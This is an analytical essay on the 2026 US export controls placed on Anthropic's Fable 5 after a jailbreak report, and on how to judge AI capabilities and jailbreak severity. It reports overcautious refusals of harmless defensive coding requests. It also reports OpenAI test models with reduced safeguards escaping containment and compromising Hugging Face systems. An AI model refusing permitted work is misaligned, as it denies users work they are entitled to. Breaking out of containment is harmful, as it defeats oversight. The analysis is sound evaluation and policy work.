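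Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan describe a quarrel over Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic obtained approval for a list of 111 organizations, then told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

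Others suspect the motive was political. The administration and Anthropic had been in conflict for months. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, had accused the company of "fear-mongering" to obtain favorable regulation. In early 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Democratic senator Mark Warner said the administration's open hostility raised "serious questions" about whether national security was the real reason. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* is more cautious and finds it hard to tell a safety concern from an attempt to crush a company the administration dislikes.

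The order's critics came from more than one side of politics. The R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, called the order "a bad idea applied badly", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic heads to Washington for crisis talks*.

The evidence for a political motive is circumstantial. The past conflict gave officials a reason to treat Anthropic harshly, and the order singled the company out. But Sacks wrote that weekend that the problem "should be easily resolved", and the department lifted the controls within three weeks, which would be odd if the aim was to ruin the company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that on June 26 another AI developer also limited a new release to selected partners at the government's request. That suggests a wider concern about hacking ability, though Anthropic, unlike the other developer, was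 under an order that carried criminal penalties.

### What the order leaves unknown

The Commerce Department sent the order as a private letter, which Bloomberg obtained and published on June 16. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on new technology essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

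Neither power, as Mayer Brown describes them, requires the department to show that a product can do something its competitors cannot, and Lutnick did not try to show this. A Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026) reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that he did not say which military uses the models would enable. Lawyers also doubt that the powers apply, because the department had long held that using software over the internet is not an export.

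On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask which tests the department had relied on and who had carried them out (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether the ability that worried officials was unique to one model, whether unrestricted models had it too, and whether the department had judged all the models by the same standard. With those answers, an outsider could tell whether officials had overstated what Fable 5 could do. The members also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

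Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that the department could have ended speculation about its motives by describing the threat and saying whether other models posed it. The department may have been justified in keeping the details of the technique secret, but it is harder to justify not saying whether officials had tried the same code on other models.

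### Which kind of error this was

On the public evidence, the clearest fault is the lack of a comparison with other models. Officials treated the bypass as proof of a serious danger, but none of them has described a test of what a user could do with other models. Anthropic gave them reason to run one on June 12, when it told them, while they were still discussing the order, that other models could achieve the same result. The government could have checked this by running a few public models on the code in Amazon's report. The NSA or CAISI may have done so in secret, and if they found that the other models failed, this judgement would have to change.

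The label "overstated capability" fits officials' claim to the press that the workaround opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos, which goes beyond what any test made public by either side has shown. It does not fit their belief that the underlying model was unusually capable, because Anthropic said the same.

The two sides argued about safeguards for most of June. Anthropic held that a narrow failure did not justify a recall, and officials wanted the gap closed. The settlement also focused on safeguards, since Anthropic trained a new filter and promised closer cooperation but left the model's abilities unchanged. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Lutnick attributed the reversal to the government's work with Anthropic on "alignment" with US interests. The reversal is therefore poor evidence that officials had changed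 their minds about what the model could do. A baseline is still needed, because how much a failed safeguard matters depends on what it was blocking.

It is also possible that officials did not judge the models' capabilities and acted because they distrusted Anthropic or its list of partners. Lutnick's letter is consistent with this explanation. Kessler's testimony contradicts it, but he named no finding that would let anyone verify his account.

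### Effects on users and defenders

Everyone who used Fable 5 lost it for about two and a half weeks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people but did not say how many had used it in its first three days. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the loss to most users was the difference between Fable 5 and the next best tool.

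Legion LegalTech, a US customer with developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23. According to Business Today (2026), the company said that the order had disrupted its operations and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". These are a plaintiff's claims, and the controls ended a week later. The case does show that the order affected an American business through its staff in an allied country, although Lutnick had cited military intelligence services.

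Security professionals warned of wider harm. AI Village argued that many people who maintain open-source software are not US citizens and depend on AI coding tools, because attackers now exploit newly reported flaws faster than before. The argument is plausible, but neither AI Village nor Moussouris identifies an attack that Fable 5 would have prevented or counts the flaws that went unrepaired. The critics' case also contains a tension, because if other models are almost as good at finding flaws, defenders could switch to them, and losing Fable 5 for 18 days did them less harm.

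The members of Project Glasswing probably lost more, because they had been using Mythos 5 for the work at which Anthropic says it beats every other model. The approved US organizations waited two weeks for access, and the remaining American and foreign partners waited longer, since Anthropic was still negotiating their access on June 30.

The most lasting effect for ordinary users is the new filter. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company did not publish the share of harmless requests that the filter stops. Fable 5 was already overcautious by design, and the open letter's signers recalled that its refusals of basic defensive tasks had become a joke among security workers on launch day.

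The second number could matter more to users, because nearly all coding requests are harmless. Suppose, using two invented figures, that one request in 100,000 uses the technique and that the filter wrongly blocks an extra one in 1,000 harmless requests. Out of ten million requests, the filter would stop 99 of the 100 real attempts and about 10,000 harmless requests.

Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the flaws described in Amazon's report and reproduce the exploit. Unless Opus 4.8 also refuses, it can fulfil the request. This matters little for security if Anthropic is right that the work was routine, but it also means that the filter produces extra false alarms while adding little protection against this particular technique. In July, Moussouris was still complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

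## What each kind of error costs

The harm from misjudging an AI system's ability depends on what the ability is for, as well as on whether a reviewer judges it too high or too low. Hospitals that relied on Epic's figure for its sepsis model probably overestimated a useful ability, which left patients with a weak alarm. The officials who restricted Fable 5 may have overestimated a dangerous ability, and if they did, they took a working tool away from its users.

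| Error | Likely harm | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating a useful ability | Unsafe reliance | Epic's sepsis model, which caught 33% of cases in an outside test |
| Understating a useful ability | Lost benefits | No well-documented case |
| Overstating a dangerous ability | Needless restriction | The June 2026 order, though officials may have evidence they have not published |
| Understating a dangerous ability | Unguarded release | No well-documented case; experts did expect AI to match virologists on a test years later than it did |

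The virology forecasts did not determine any release decision, so they show only how such an error could arise. An ability can also belong in more than one row. Skill at finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, so a reviewer who overstates it may lead a company to neglect its security checks and a government to restrict the model.

Overstatement encourages unsafe reliance partly because it makes checking seem less worthwhile. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task alone or give it to an AI system and check the result. In one of their examples, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If the worker hands over every task, catches a share φ of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks, the success rate is

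0.65 + 0.35 × 0.75 × φ

The worker must catch at least 38% of the errors to do as well as before. In this model, the benefit of checking is proportional to how often the AI is wrong. A worker who believes the AI is right 95% of the time therefore expects only a seventh of the real benefit and may stop checking. Huang and colleagues also show that workers with accurate beliefs may check too little when a failure harms them less than it harms their employer, so better information would not prevent all unsafe reliance.

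### When to restrict a system

Suppose an official must decide whether to restrict a model that may have a dangerous ability. Let p be the probability that it has the ability, F the cost of a needless restriction and M the cost of a missed danger. Restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and releasing it has an expected cost of pM. The official should restrict it when

pM > (1 − p)F

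which is the same as

p > F/(F + M)

Doctors can use a rule of this form to decide whether to treat a disease they cannot confirm, as de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) explain in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies an equivalent rule to the release of AI models.

Suppose a needless restriction costs $20 million and a missed danger costs $980 million. The official should then restrict the model if the probability that it is dangerous is above 20/(20 + 980), or 2%, and release it if the probability is lower. At 5%, releasing the model has an expected cost of $49 million and restricting it $19 million. At 1%, the expected costs are $9.8 million and $19.8 million.

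M includes only the harm that a restriction would prevent, minus any benefits it would take away even if the danger is real. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of AI release, points out that restricting a model does not take an ability away from adversaries who already have an adequate substitute. If Anthropic was right that weaker public models could do the same work as Fable 5, M was close to zero in June 2026 and the threshold was close to 100%.

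M is also hard to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that limits on dangerous abilities should rest on expected harm, but finds that data on biological risks are scarce. With F still at $20 million, the threshold falls from 9% to 0.1% as M rises from $200 million to $20 billion. Two officials who agree about what a model can do may therefore disagree about whether to restrict it because they estimate M differently.

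Intuition can produce a very different threshold from the formula. For one form of tuberculosis, calculations suggest treating patients when the probability of disease exceeds 2% or 3%, but most doctors say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation, from de Rooij and colleagues, is that doctors consider a death from unnecessary treatment worse than a death from untreated disease. Officials may feel similarly about the harm they cause by restricting a model, or the harm they allow by releasing it.

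### When a biased estimate changes the decision

A reviewer's error has no immediate cost if it leaves the decision unchanged. If it does change the decision, the extra expected cost is

(F + M) × |p − t|

where p is the best available estimate and t is the threshold. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), a study of AI models that predict outcomes, uses a measure of the same form. With the invented costs above and a threshold of 2%, the results are:

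| Best estimate | Reviewer's estimate | Reviewer's decision | Extra expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | Restrict (correct) | None |
| 10% | 30% | Restrict (correct) | None |
| 1% | 3% | Restrict (wrong) | $10 million |
| 3% | 1% | Release (wrong) | $10 million |
| 10% | 1% | Release (wrong) | $80 million |

In the top row, an error of 45 percentage points costs nothing because it doesn't cross the threshold, while errors of two points that do cross it cost $10 million. When the threshold is this low, slightly overstating a remote danger can lead to a needless restriction. But a needless restriction costs at most $20 million, while a missed danger can cost $980 million.

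### When another test is worth the delay

Another test is useful only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. With the same costs, the formulas that de Rooij and colleagues give for medical tests imply that the official should consider the test only if the probability of danger is between about 0.2% and 15.5%. Below that range, the official should release the model even if the test flags it, and above that range, the official should restrict the model even if the test does not flag it.

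At the 2% threshold, deciding without the test has an expected cost of $19.6 million whichever way the official chooses. Following the test's result reduces this to $3.9 million, so it is worth running the test if it and the delay together cost less than $15.7 million. At a probability of 10%, the limit is $6.4 million. The cost of delay includes the benefits users lose if the model stays off the market during the test, or the harm it may do if it stays available.

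A test that flags nearly every model is much less useful. If it flags 90% of dangerous models and 85% of harmless ones, it can change the decision only when the probability that a model is dangerous, before testing, is between 1.9% and 3.0%. Kaur uses the same two pairs of rates to show that a tester's success in attacking a model means little unless we know how often the same attack succeeds against acceptable models.

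Ruling out rare dangers also takes very large tests. Kaur considers a regulator who starts out thinking a model is as likely to be unsafe as acceptable, and who treats missing a danger as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, and an acceptable model does so half as often. The regulator then needs 915 prompts without a harmful answer before releasing the model. If the unsafe model fails on only one prompt in 10,000, the regulator needs 92,097. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

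### What a health service could lose by underrating a tool

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening illustrates the harm that understating a useful ability could do, although it does not document a reviewer making that mistake. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on 105,934 women randomly assigned to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them detect cancers.

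| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

These figures imply that screening 100,000 women would find about 640 cancers with AI and 500 without it. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports a similar increase in detection, 29%, and says that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A health service that rejected the system because it expected no improvement would detect about 140 fewer cancers per 100,000 women screened and use far more of its radiologists' time, without reducing false alarms among healthy women.

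The benefit to patients is less certain than the increase in detection. Cancers diagnosed between screenings fell by only about 20 per 100,000 women, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many of the additional cancers, if missed, might therefore not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early could save lives, but it could also lead to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm. Kristina Lång, one of the researchers, told Medical Dialogues in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that studies of later screening rounds and cost-effectiveness were still needed.

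A reviewer would also have had better grounds for doubt a few years earlier. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports that an interim analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* could mislead a reviewer about how AI would affect ordinary screening. In the study, AI support reduced the share of cancers that radiologists found from 81% to 75% and raised the share of healthy women they correctly cleared from 67% to 86%. But half of the 758 mammograms showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, and the radiologists working without AI raised many more false alarms than they would in practice. A hospital that relied on this study alone might wrongly expect its radiologists to miss more cancers with AI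 support.

### Trust after false alarms

The decision rule leaves out how one warning affects the next. If officials restrict every model that has a 3% chance of a dangerous ability, about 97 of every 100 restrictions will turn out to be unnecessary, even if each was a sound decision at the time. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the same problem with workplace alarms. Designers set them to go off at the slightest irregularity so that they miss few real emergencies. As a result, most alarms are false, and operators may respond slowly or not at all.

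Studies of tornado warnings disagree about how much false alarms matter for the public. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* finds that between 1986 and 2004, tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher share of false alarms, other things being equal. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the Southeast for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Casualties measure harm more directly, but areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the first study did not capture.

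Officials may reduce the damage by including a probability in their warnings. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes research by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, who found that people were more likely to trust and follow a weather warning that gave a probability. An official who says there is a 3% chance that a model has a dangerous ability has not made a false prediction if the model turns out to lack it.

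Missed dangers can damage trust too. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts two volcanic crises. People later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean to be justified, although the expected eruption did not happen. The failure to warn people before the 1985 eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia drew lasting criticism.

These studies may not carry over to AI, where people can rarely see whether a warning was right. Some critics already accuse AI researchers of crying wolf, as Jones (2026) does in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, but that is an opinion piece and does not measure public trust. Fear of this accusation may also keep people silent. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected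 blame if nothing happened. Officials who hear only from people willing to risk that blame may underestimate a danger.

### Under-use after a visible failure

Useful systems can lose users after making mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing that a correct diagram would earn them 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents among those who had seen one failure, 24 cents among those who had seen three, and 21 cents among those who had seen five.

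A person who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and who ignored risk and effort, would have bid up to 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on the group. Participants in every group bid less, but their bids fell more slowly than the tool's success rate. This is some evidence of general caution and little evidence that people overreact to each additional failure. The low bids may also have been reasonable, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted they could write good ones.

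Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference in the bids. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with a parenting chatbot had supported the idea that strange errors are especially damaging, and this result weakens it. The two studies used very different tools and tasks, so the effect may depend on what people use a system for.

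People also reject good advice even when they could confirm that it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the public with participants from the US Military Academy at West Point. On tasks where they could see the correct answer, the public failed to follow correct advice from an algorithm 45.1% of the time, and the West Point group 44.4%. Under-use can therefore be common even among people with professional training, but these figures do not show that an earlier failure caused it.

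### The case for caution and the reply

Those who favour caution argue that the harm from a missed danger may be irreversible, while officials can lift a needless restriction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, dangerous abilities may also go undetected before release because models have become better at telling tests from real use. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that governments will neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before acting. They note that calls for more evidence helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s.

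Opponents reply that the benefits of AI are certain and the catastrophic risks are speculative, an argument that *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out in detail. But even a small probability of harm can justify a restriction if the harm would be large enough. A better objection is that restrictions may prevent little harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. It argues instead for strengthening defences across society, which would still help if a dangerous model became available.

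Both sides value better evidence. Casper and colleagues want regulators to start by making risks easier to identify and study, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* calls on governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal.

A partial restriction can also lower the cost of caution. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In the invented example, suppose safeguards cost users $2 million and prevent half of the $980 million harm. They are worth adding when the probability of danger exceeds 2/(2 + 490), or about 0.4%, compared with 2% for a full restriction.

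Reviewers should not try to be cautious by raising their estimate of what a model can do. The decision rule already accounts for the severity of the harm through M, and a 2% threshold allows for 49 needless restrictions to prevent one missed danger. A reviewer who reports a 0.5% chance as 5% "to be safe" counts that severity twice and, with these figures, adds $15 million to the expected cost.

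## How a review could obtain an accurate capability profile

The public case for restricting Fable 5 lacked a comparison with other models. Such a comparison is one of several checks a reviewer can use to build a capability profile. Most of these checks require some reading or computing, but trials with people can take months.

### Checking the claim against the test

Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers summarizes a method from a longer paper by the same researchers, *Measurement to Meaning*. The reviewer first decides whether a claim is about something a test can measure directly, such as arithmetic accuracy (a *criterion*), or something abstract, such as intelligence (a *construct*). The reviewer then writes out the exact claim and checks whether the evidence supports it. A high arithmetic score supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but not the claim that it is intelligent.

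The last step involves five kinds of validity. The guide applies them to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. Experts with doctorates answer only 65% of the questions correctly. Some developers cite high scores on GPQA as proof of scientific reasoning.

| Validity | Question for the reviewer | What GPQA would need to show general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Many types of reasoning |
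| Criterion | Does it agree with an established standard? | Comparison with other reasoning tests |
| Construct | Does it measure the ability in the claim? | Evidence that scores reflect reasoning in general |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Tasks outside science, such as logic puzzles |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the result? | Guidance on what a high score does not mean |

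The researchers conclude that GPQA mostly supports the narrow claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim about specialized science in general would need questions from more fields, including open-ended ones. A claim about general reasoning is largely unsupported.

This method catches errors of scope, such as officials' claim in June 2026 that the workaround opened all of Mythos's hacking abilities.

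The guide describes its ratings as subjective and reports no experiment on whether the method improves policymakers' judgments. The method takes little more than reading time if the developer has described the test properly. To make proper descriptions more likely, the researchers propose that developers in critical fields such as healthcare state, before deployment, which claims their tests support and why.

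### Testing with and without safeguards

A tester can run the same tasks on the model without its safeguards and on the product that users get. The first result measures capability, and the second shows what users can expect. Having both prevents the confusion that Fable 5's fallback scores caused.

An official also needs to know how hard the safeguards are to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while FAR.AI did not break those on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That result covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried. Days later, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), by Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's head, Gleave, mentioned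 a technique that had broadly defeated GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards and obtained help with cyberattacks.

Safeguards can also block too much, and a product that refused every request would pass any test that checks only for refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests.

Testing without safeguards requires the developer's cooperation and a well-isolated computer system. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to contain them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although no one had told them to target Hugging Face.

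### Running the same task on other models and on people

To find out what a new model adds, a tester gives the same task to other available models and to people without AI. If s is the success rate, the gain for a user who can choose the best alternative is

gain = s(new model) − max[s(other models), s(people without AI)]

Suppose a new model succeeds at a task 60% of the time, an older public model 55%, and people with only the internet 20%. Because the older model is already available, the new one adds five percentage points. A reviewer who compares the new model only with people would overstate that gain as 40 points.

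Reviewers can test other models fairly quickly. Anthropic did so within about two weeks for the flaws described in Amazon's report. The comparison is fair only if each model gets the same tools and number of attempts. Measuring what people can do takes longer, but guesses are a poor substitute, as the virologists' forecasts for the Active Site trial showed.

### Minimum standards for elicitation

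A minimum standard would set how much effort testers must make before reporting that a model cannot do something. It could require them to publish the tools, time, budget and number of attempts they allowed, and to show how the score changed as they allowed more. If the score was still rising when they stopped, the reviewer would know that the model's limit was above the reported score.

Even a long run of failures leaves room for some ability. If a model fails n independent attempts at a task, its success rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

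1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten failures with no successes are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, 30 failures with up to about 10%, and 300 failures with up to 1%. These figures assume that the testers used a good method. If they gave the model the wrong tools, even a thousand failures would be weak evidence of what it could do with the right ones.

The best evidence for such standards is that scores have moved a long way when only the testing changed, as with GPT-4 Turbo and buffer overflows. Current practice is uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic's "strong elicitation" in tests of autonomous research and scheming. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the same index gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, a grade that means "uneven validity or elicitation" and little outside input.

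More effort costs money, and a standard that set a fixed budget would soon be out of date. A rule requiring testers to continue until extra effort stops helping would last longer, though a determined developer could still choose a poor method and stop early.

### Trials of real tasks

In a trial, people use the system for the work the reviewer cares about, and testers measure the result. The reviewer doesn't have to infer performance at work from performance on a test, so a trial corrects errors of scope that no benchmark can. The Swedish screening trial counted the cancers found with and without AI, which is far more informative for a health service than a vendor's accuracy figure.

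Trials are expensive. The Active Site trial would have taken nearly 24,000 hours of its participants' time if everyone had attended every session.

A review can also use a cheaper design. A hospital can run a tool in the background without showing staff its output, as the Massachusetts hospitals did with Epic's sepsis model, and compare its warnings with what happened to the patients. An office can give a model a dozen recent jobs and grade the results as it would an employee's. Neither design measures how people behave once they rely on the tool, and a dozen jobs are too few to show which of two similar models is better.

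### Expiry dates

A review could put an expiry date on its capability profile so that readers don't treat an old result as current. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes that every major evaluation framework include a sunset clause, under which its benchmarks lapse unless someone checks that they still measure what they should.

A yearly review would be too infrequent to keep a profile of a leading model accurate. If the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, it more than triples in a year.

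A profile should also expire when something important changes, such as the model, a safeguard, the fallback or the best alternative on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI medical devices includes a similar idea, the Predetermined Change Control Plan, in which a maker describes in advance how it will modify a device and test each modification.

Someone must then pay to repeat the tests and monitor the product in use. Issues in Science and Technology cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found that monitoring after release remains underdeveloped compared with testing before it.

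### Who has access now

#### The US government

The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for creating, within 60 days, a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". As part of that process, the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". By the same deadline, the order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

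Thirty days is enough to run benchmarks, test safeguards and try the same tasks on other models, but too short for a trial like Active Site's, which lasted eight weeks. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

The order's benchmark covers hacking, so it would not reveal a dangerous ability in biology. The order does not name CAISI, but it gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through NIST, which includes CAISI. After the dispute in June, Anthropic separately promised designated government partners early access to its models and their safeguards, with help from its technical staff.

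The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes the benchmark as the foundation for a workable mandatory review, although the order rules out licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that licensing has arrived anyway. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Axios reported in July that officials had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

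#### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute, which quickly got past the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, works by agreement with developers.

In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice accept duties that go further than those in the US framework. METR (2025) published a template for company safety policies that includes independent outside assessments, deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and a review of the policy at least once a year or after a material change. METR says the template draws mainly on the code but may not fully comply with it.

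#### METR inside Anthropic

METR has had some of the deepest access of any outside group. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, though Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

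METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. The estimate describes the company's rate of progress rather than what any one model can do, but it shows what access can add to a developer's own account. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. It also says those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

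### A severity scale for jailbreaks

A *jailbreak* is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. In June 2026, developers and officials had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

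Graders score a jailbreak on four measures and add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise that level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. If the jailbreak scores zero on the first measure, they stop there and grade it CJS-0.

| Measure | Low score | High score | Amazon's technique, on public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused | Zero, if Anthropic's tests of other models are right |
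| Breadth | Works on one flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack | Worked on several flaws; full range unknown |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Unknown |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or stays confidential | Already public | Low while the report stayed confidential |

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it is measured. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

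If officials and Anthropic had used the scale in June 2026, they would first have had to make the missing comparison and ask whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's results, they could, so the jailbreak would have been rated CJS-0. If the NSA had contrary results, it could have presented them as part of that comparison.

The scale might still not have settled the dispute. Officials feared that the same technique could unlock more than the researchers had shown. The breadth score partly covers this concern, but graders who give a zero for capability gain stop before scoring breadth. It would be safer to require graders to try the technique on harder tasks before giving a zero. The scale also would not have bound the Commerce Department or addressed its suspicions about who was using Mythos 5.

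Anthropic had an interest in the design because it wrote the rule about zeros after an episode in which that rule would have cleared its product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object to developers grading jailbreaks in their own models, because a low grade protects a company's reputation. They want public grading criteria, appeals to independent experts and eventually an outside body that grades reports for all developers. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed its own rating system (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It resembles the system security workers use to score ordinary software flaws.

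### A worked profile of Claude Fable 5

The profile below describes Fable 5 as of July 31, 2026, with its classifiers on and Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

| Task or property | Best evidence | Conditions | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science questions | At least 89% right on the questions it answered itself; 93% for the product with its fallback | Vals AI, June; multiple choice | Score without classifiers, especially in biology and chemistry |
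| Freelance projects | 15.8% done as well as a professional | Center for AI Safety, July; up to 24 hours and $150 per project, with a second agent as critic | Success rate at lower budgets |
| Long computer tasks | 22.8% passed on tasks it did alone | Agents' Last Exam | Result on the tasks its safeguards blocked |
| Finding software flaws | Found those in Amazon's report; weaker models found them too | Anthropic's tests; no success rates or numbers of attempts | Whether the bypass reaches abilities that only Mythos 5 has |
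| Helping novices with dangerous biology | None for this model; models from 2025 gave no clear benefit in core laboratory tasks | Active Site trial, summer 2025 | Uplift with and without classifiers |
| Resisting misuse | The UK institute got past the safeguards within hours; FAR.AI's attacks failed | Different testers and methods | How the safeguards fare against attacks nobody has published |
| Answering harmless requests | The July filter blocks more of them than before | Anthropic's statement | The share it blocks |

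*Expires:* when Anthropic changes the model, its classifiers or its fallback, or on October 31, 2026, whichever comes first.

The science scores predate the July filter, so a strict reviewer would already want those tests repeated. The whole profile was out of date by December, when Fable 5.2 was the current version.

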